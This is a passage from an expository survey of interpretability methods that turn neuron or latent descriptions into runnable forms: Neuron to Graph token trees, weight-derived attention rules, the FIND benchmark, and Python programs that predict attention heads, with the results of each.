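### Neuron to Graph

Running a semantic regex requires a language model to decide, for example, what counts as a colour. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced descriptions that run without a language model. The method reduces each of a neuron's top-activating examples to the few tokens that matter for its activation.

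Suppose one example for the "stop" feature is "I told you she won't stop talking". The method finds the token with the highest activation, "stop", and discards everything after it. It then adds earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value, which leaves "won't stop". Next, it masks each remaining context token and calculates

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \frac{\text{activation with the token masked}}{\text{activation with the token present}}$$

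The paper prints the fraction upside down. "Won't" would have an importance of 1, because the feature doesn't fire without it. A small language model, DistilBERT, then generates replacements for the important tokens, such as "don't", "can't" and "please". The method keeps those that produce at least half the original activation.

The surviving phrases go into a tree that starts from the last token and works backwards, with wildcards for tokens that don't matter. To predict an activation, a program looks up the current token, follows the tree back through the preceding tokens and returns the value stored at the end of the path, or zero if there is no match. This lookup needs no scorer. Building trees for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or around nine seconds per neuron.

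Foote and colleagues built each tree from ten top-activating examples and tested it on ten others. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They compared the trees with two simpler tables, one listing single tokens that activated the neuron and the other listing each such token with the five before it.

| Layer | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Tree: F1 | Single tokens: F1 | Longer phrases: F1 |
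|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The trees beat both tables in every layer, but they describe neurons well only in about the first two layers. Neurons in later layers depend on more context and respond to ideas that many different words can express. The trees match exact tokens, so each wording of an idea needs its own path. The model was also a favourable case, because its design discourages polysemantic neurons.

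Trees are easy to search and compare. The researchers found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same trees. They also looked for neurons with the same token as both trigger and context, and found one that responds to many different tokens when they complete a repeated sequence, such as "ab" followed later by another "ab". This neuron shows a weakness of the format, because its tree can only list examples of what one sentence could describe as "a sequence that has already occurred in the text".

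*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied a modified version of Neuron to Graph (N2G) to SAE latents because measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer would have cost too much. The researchers also replaced the latents' activations with the values N2G predicted and ran GPT-2 small on the result. The descriptions accounted for more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did, but the researchers note that the method captures only very simple patterns. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses N2G to find the patterns behind latents for steps of reasoning.

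Ordinary sentences can go through a similar replacement test if a language model predicts the activations from them. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tried this with transcoder latents. Even after the researchers adjusted the predicted activations to a realistic distribution, using them worked no better than replacing the whole feed-forward network's output with zeros. They attribute this to descriptions that weren't specific enough, which made the simulated latents fire where the real ones don't.

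### Rules from the weights

Top-activating examples show what makes a feature fire but not what stops it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived both from the weights of GPT-2 small. They studied SAE latents for the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and adds up what those tokens contribute. For an output latent with encoder direction $u$, the researchers calculate

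$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u \qquad\qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

Here $k$ is an input latent at an earlier token, and $q$ is an input latent at the current token. Their decoder directions are $d_k$ and $d_q$, and the $W$ matrices are the head's weights. The first score measures how much $k$ raises the output latent, and the second how much attention $q$ draws to $k$. If both are positive, the pair gives a rule such as "'If', then later 'then'". If another latent attracts more attention but has a negative value score, its presence suppresses the output.

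One output latent fires towards the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://". Its activation falls if "twitter" appears in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". A label based on examples would be "web addresses", which misses this exception. To test whether such tokens cause the drop, the researchers inserted them into texts, and activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few rules that depend on counting, such as one for a latent that responds more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

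Around 100 rules were enough to describe more than half of the latents well, but results were worse in later layers. The test compared the strongest activations with random texts where the latent was inactive, so it gives little evidence about weak activations or near misses. A computer can easily apply 100 rules, but a person who reads them may still not know what the latent is for. Outside the first layer, the rules also refer to input latents that need their own descriptions.

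### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the true description of a real feature, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 artificial functions whose rules they knew. A language model could run each function on inputs it chose, and then had to describe the function. For functions on numbers and on strings of letters, it also had to write Python code that computes the same function.

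The researchers scored the code by running it. Numerical outputs had to have a squared error below 10% of the function's average squared value, and strings had to match exactly. To score a description in words, they had a judge model choose which of three input-output pairs fit it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Model | Numbers, code | Strings, code | Strings, words |
|---|---|---|---|
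| Llama 2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

The gap between 0.23 and 0.82 comes mostly from the difference between the two tests. The description "changes the last letter" would probably be enough to pick out the right pair, while code has to produce the right letter. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test for verbal descriptions is more forgiving. The low scores for code also reflect the programming ability of models from 2023, which newer models far exceed.

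Code exposes mistakes clearly, as one of GPT-4's failures shows. The function it was trying to describe stayed near 9.7 for low numbers, dropped steeply around 6 and levelled off at 0.7. GPT-4 correctly identified two flat stretches with a drop between them, but placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its code returns 0.7 for an input of 5, but the true output is 8.05, a value that had already appeared in GPT-4's own experiments. A judge that tests only a few inputs could miss the same error in a sentence.

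### Python in place of attention heads

The recent work closest to writing code that predicts activations is about whole attention heads. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed language models examples of how a head distributes its attention and asked for a Python function that predicts the distribution from the text alone. The models could revise each program once, after seeing where its predictions were best and worst. Generating the 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

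Programs often fitted other heads better than the one they were written for. In TinyLlama, a small open model, a head's own program overlapped with its real attention by 0.28 on average, while the best of the programs written for all the model's heads reached 0.67. Finding the best match meant comparing each of 704 programs with each of 704 heads, almost half a million pairs. Doing this with sentences would have required a language model to interpret each sentence.

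Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. However, some of those heads did very little. In TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Many of the best-matched heads were probably attention sinks. The evidence is better for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, where programs did less damage than deletion at every level tested.

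Similar programs for single neurons or SAE latents seem to be missing from the literature, or are at least hard to find. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs Python while investigating SAE latents, but it still writes its conclusions in ordinary language. A program for the "stop" feature could be very short:

```python
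def activation(words, t):
    if t > 0 and words[t] == "stop" and words[t-1] in {"don't", "won't"}:
        return 9
    return 0
```

Unlike a semantic regex, this function predicts a number, so it could return 8 for one trigger and 1 for another. It could also hold a list of 160 exceptions or check whether a sequence has occurred before.

### What running a description adds, and where it stops

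Writing a description as a program makes it practical to test it on large amounts of ordinary text. Finding the error in the label "years 2000 and 2001" took about 3,000 random excerpts. EleutherAI gives a figure of up to 800 tokens for five excerpts, so a language model would have to read up to 480,000 tokens to score that one label. A program could make the same predictions almost instantly, though the researcher would still have to run the model under study to get the real activations.

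When a description is written as a program, a wrong prediction means the description is wrong, because no scorer has to interpret it. In small enough cases, a computer can check every possible input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a method that either proves that a symbolic program reproduces a small circuit's behaviour or returns a counterexample. But the search for programs covers only certain templates, so finding counterexamples to all of those doesn't rule out a different kind of program.

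Programs lose this exactness when a condition depends on meaning. FIND also includes functions that respond to concepts, such as road transport. The researchers knew exactly what these functions should do, but they still had to put a language model, Vicuna-13B, inside each one to decide which words fit the concept. For road transport, Vicuna gives "car" 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13. Another model would give different values, so whether "bicycle" counts as a mistake depends on the model used. FIND requires descriptions of these functions only in words.

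Many features in later layers are probably of this kind. In those layers, semantic regexes use fields more often, and the trees of exact tokens get worse. A program can still limit how much it leaves to a language model. For the "p.m." feature, it could search for "p.m." and use the model only to check whether the words before it are a time of day.
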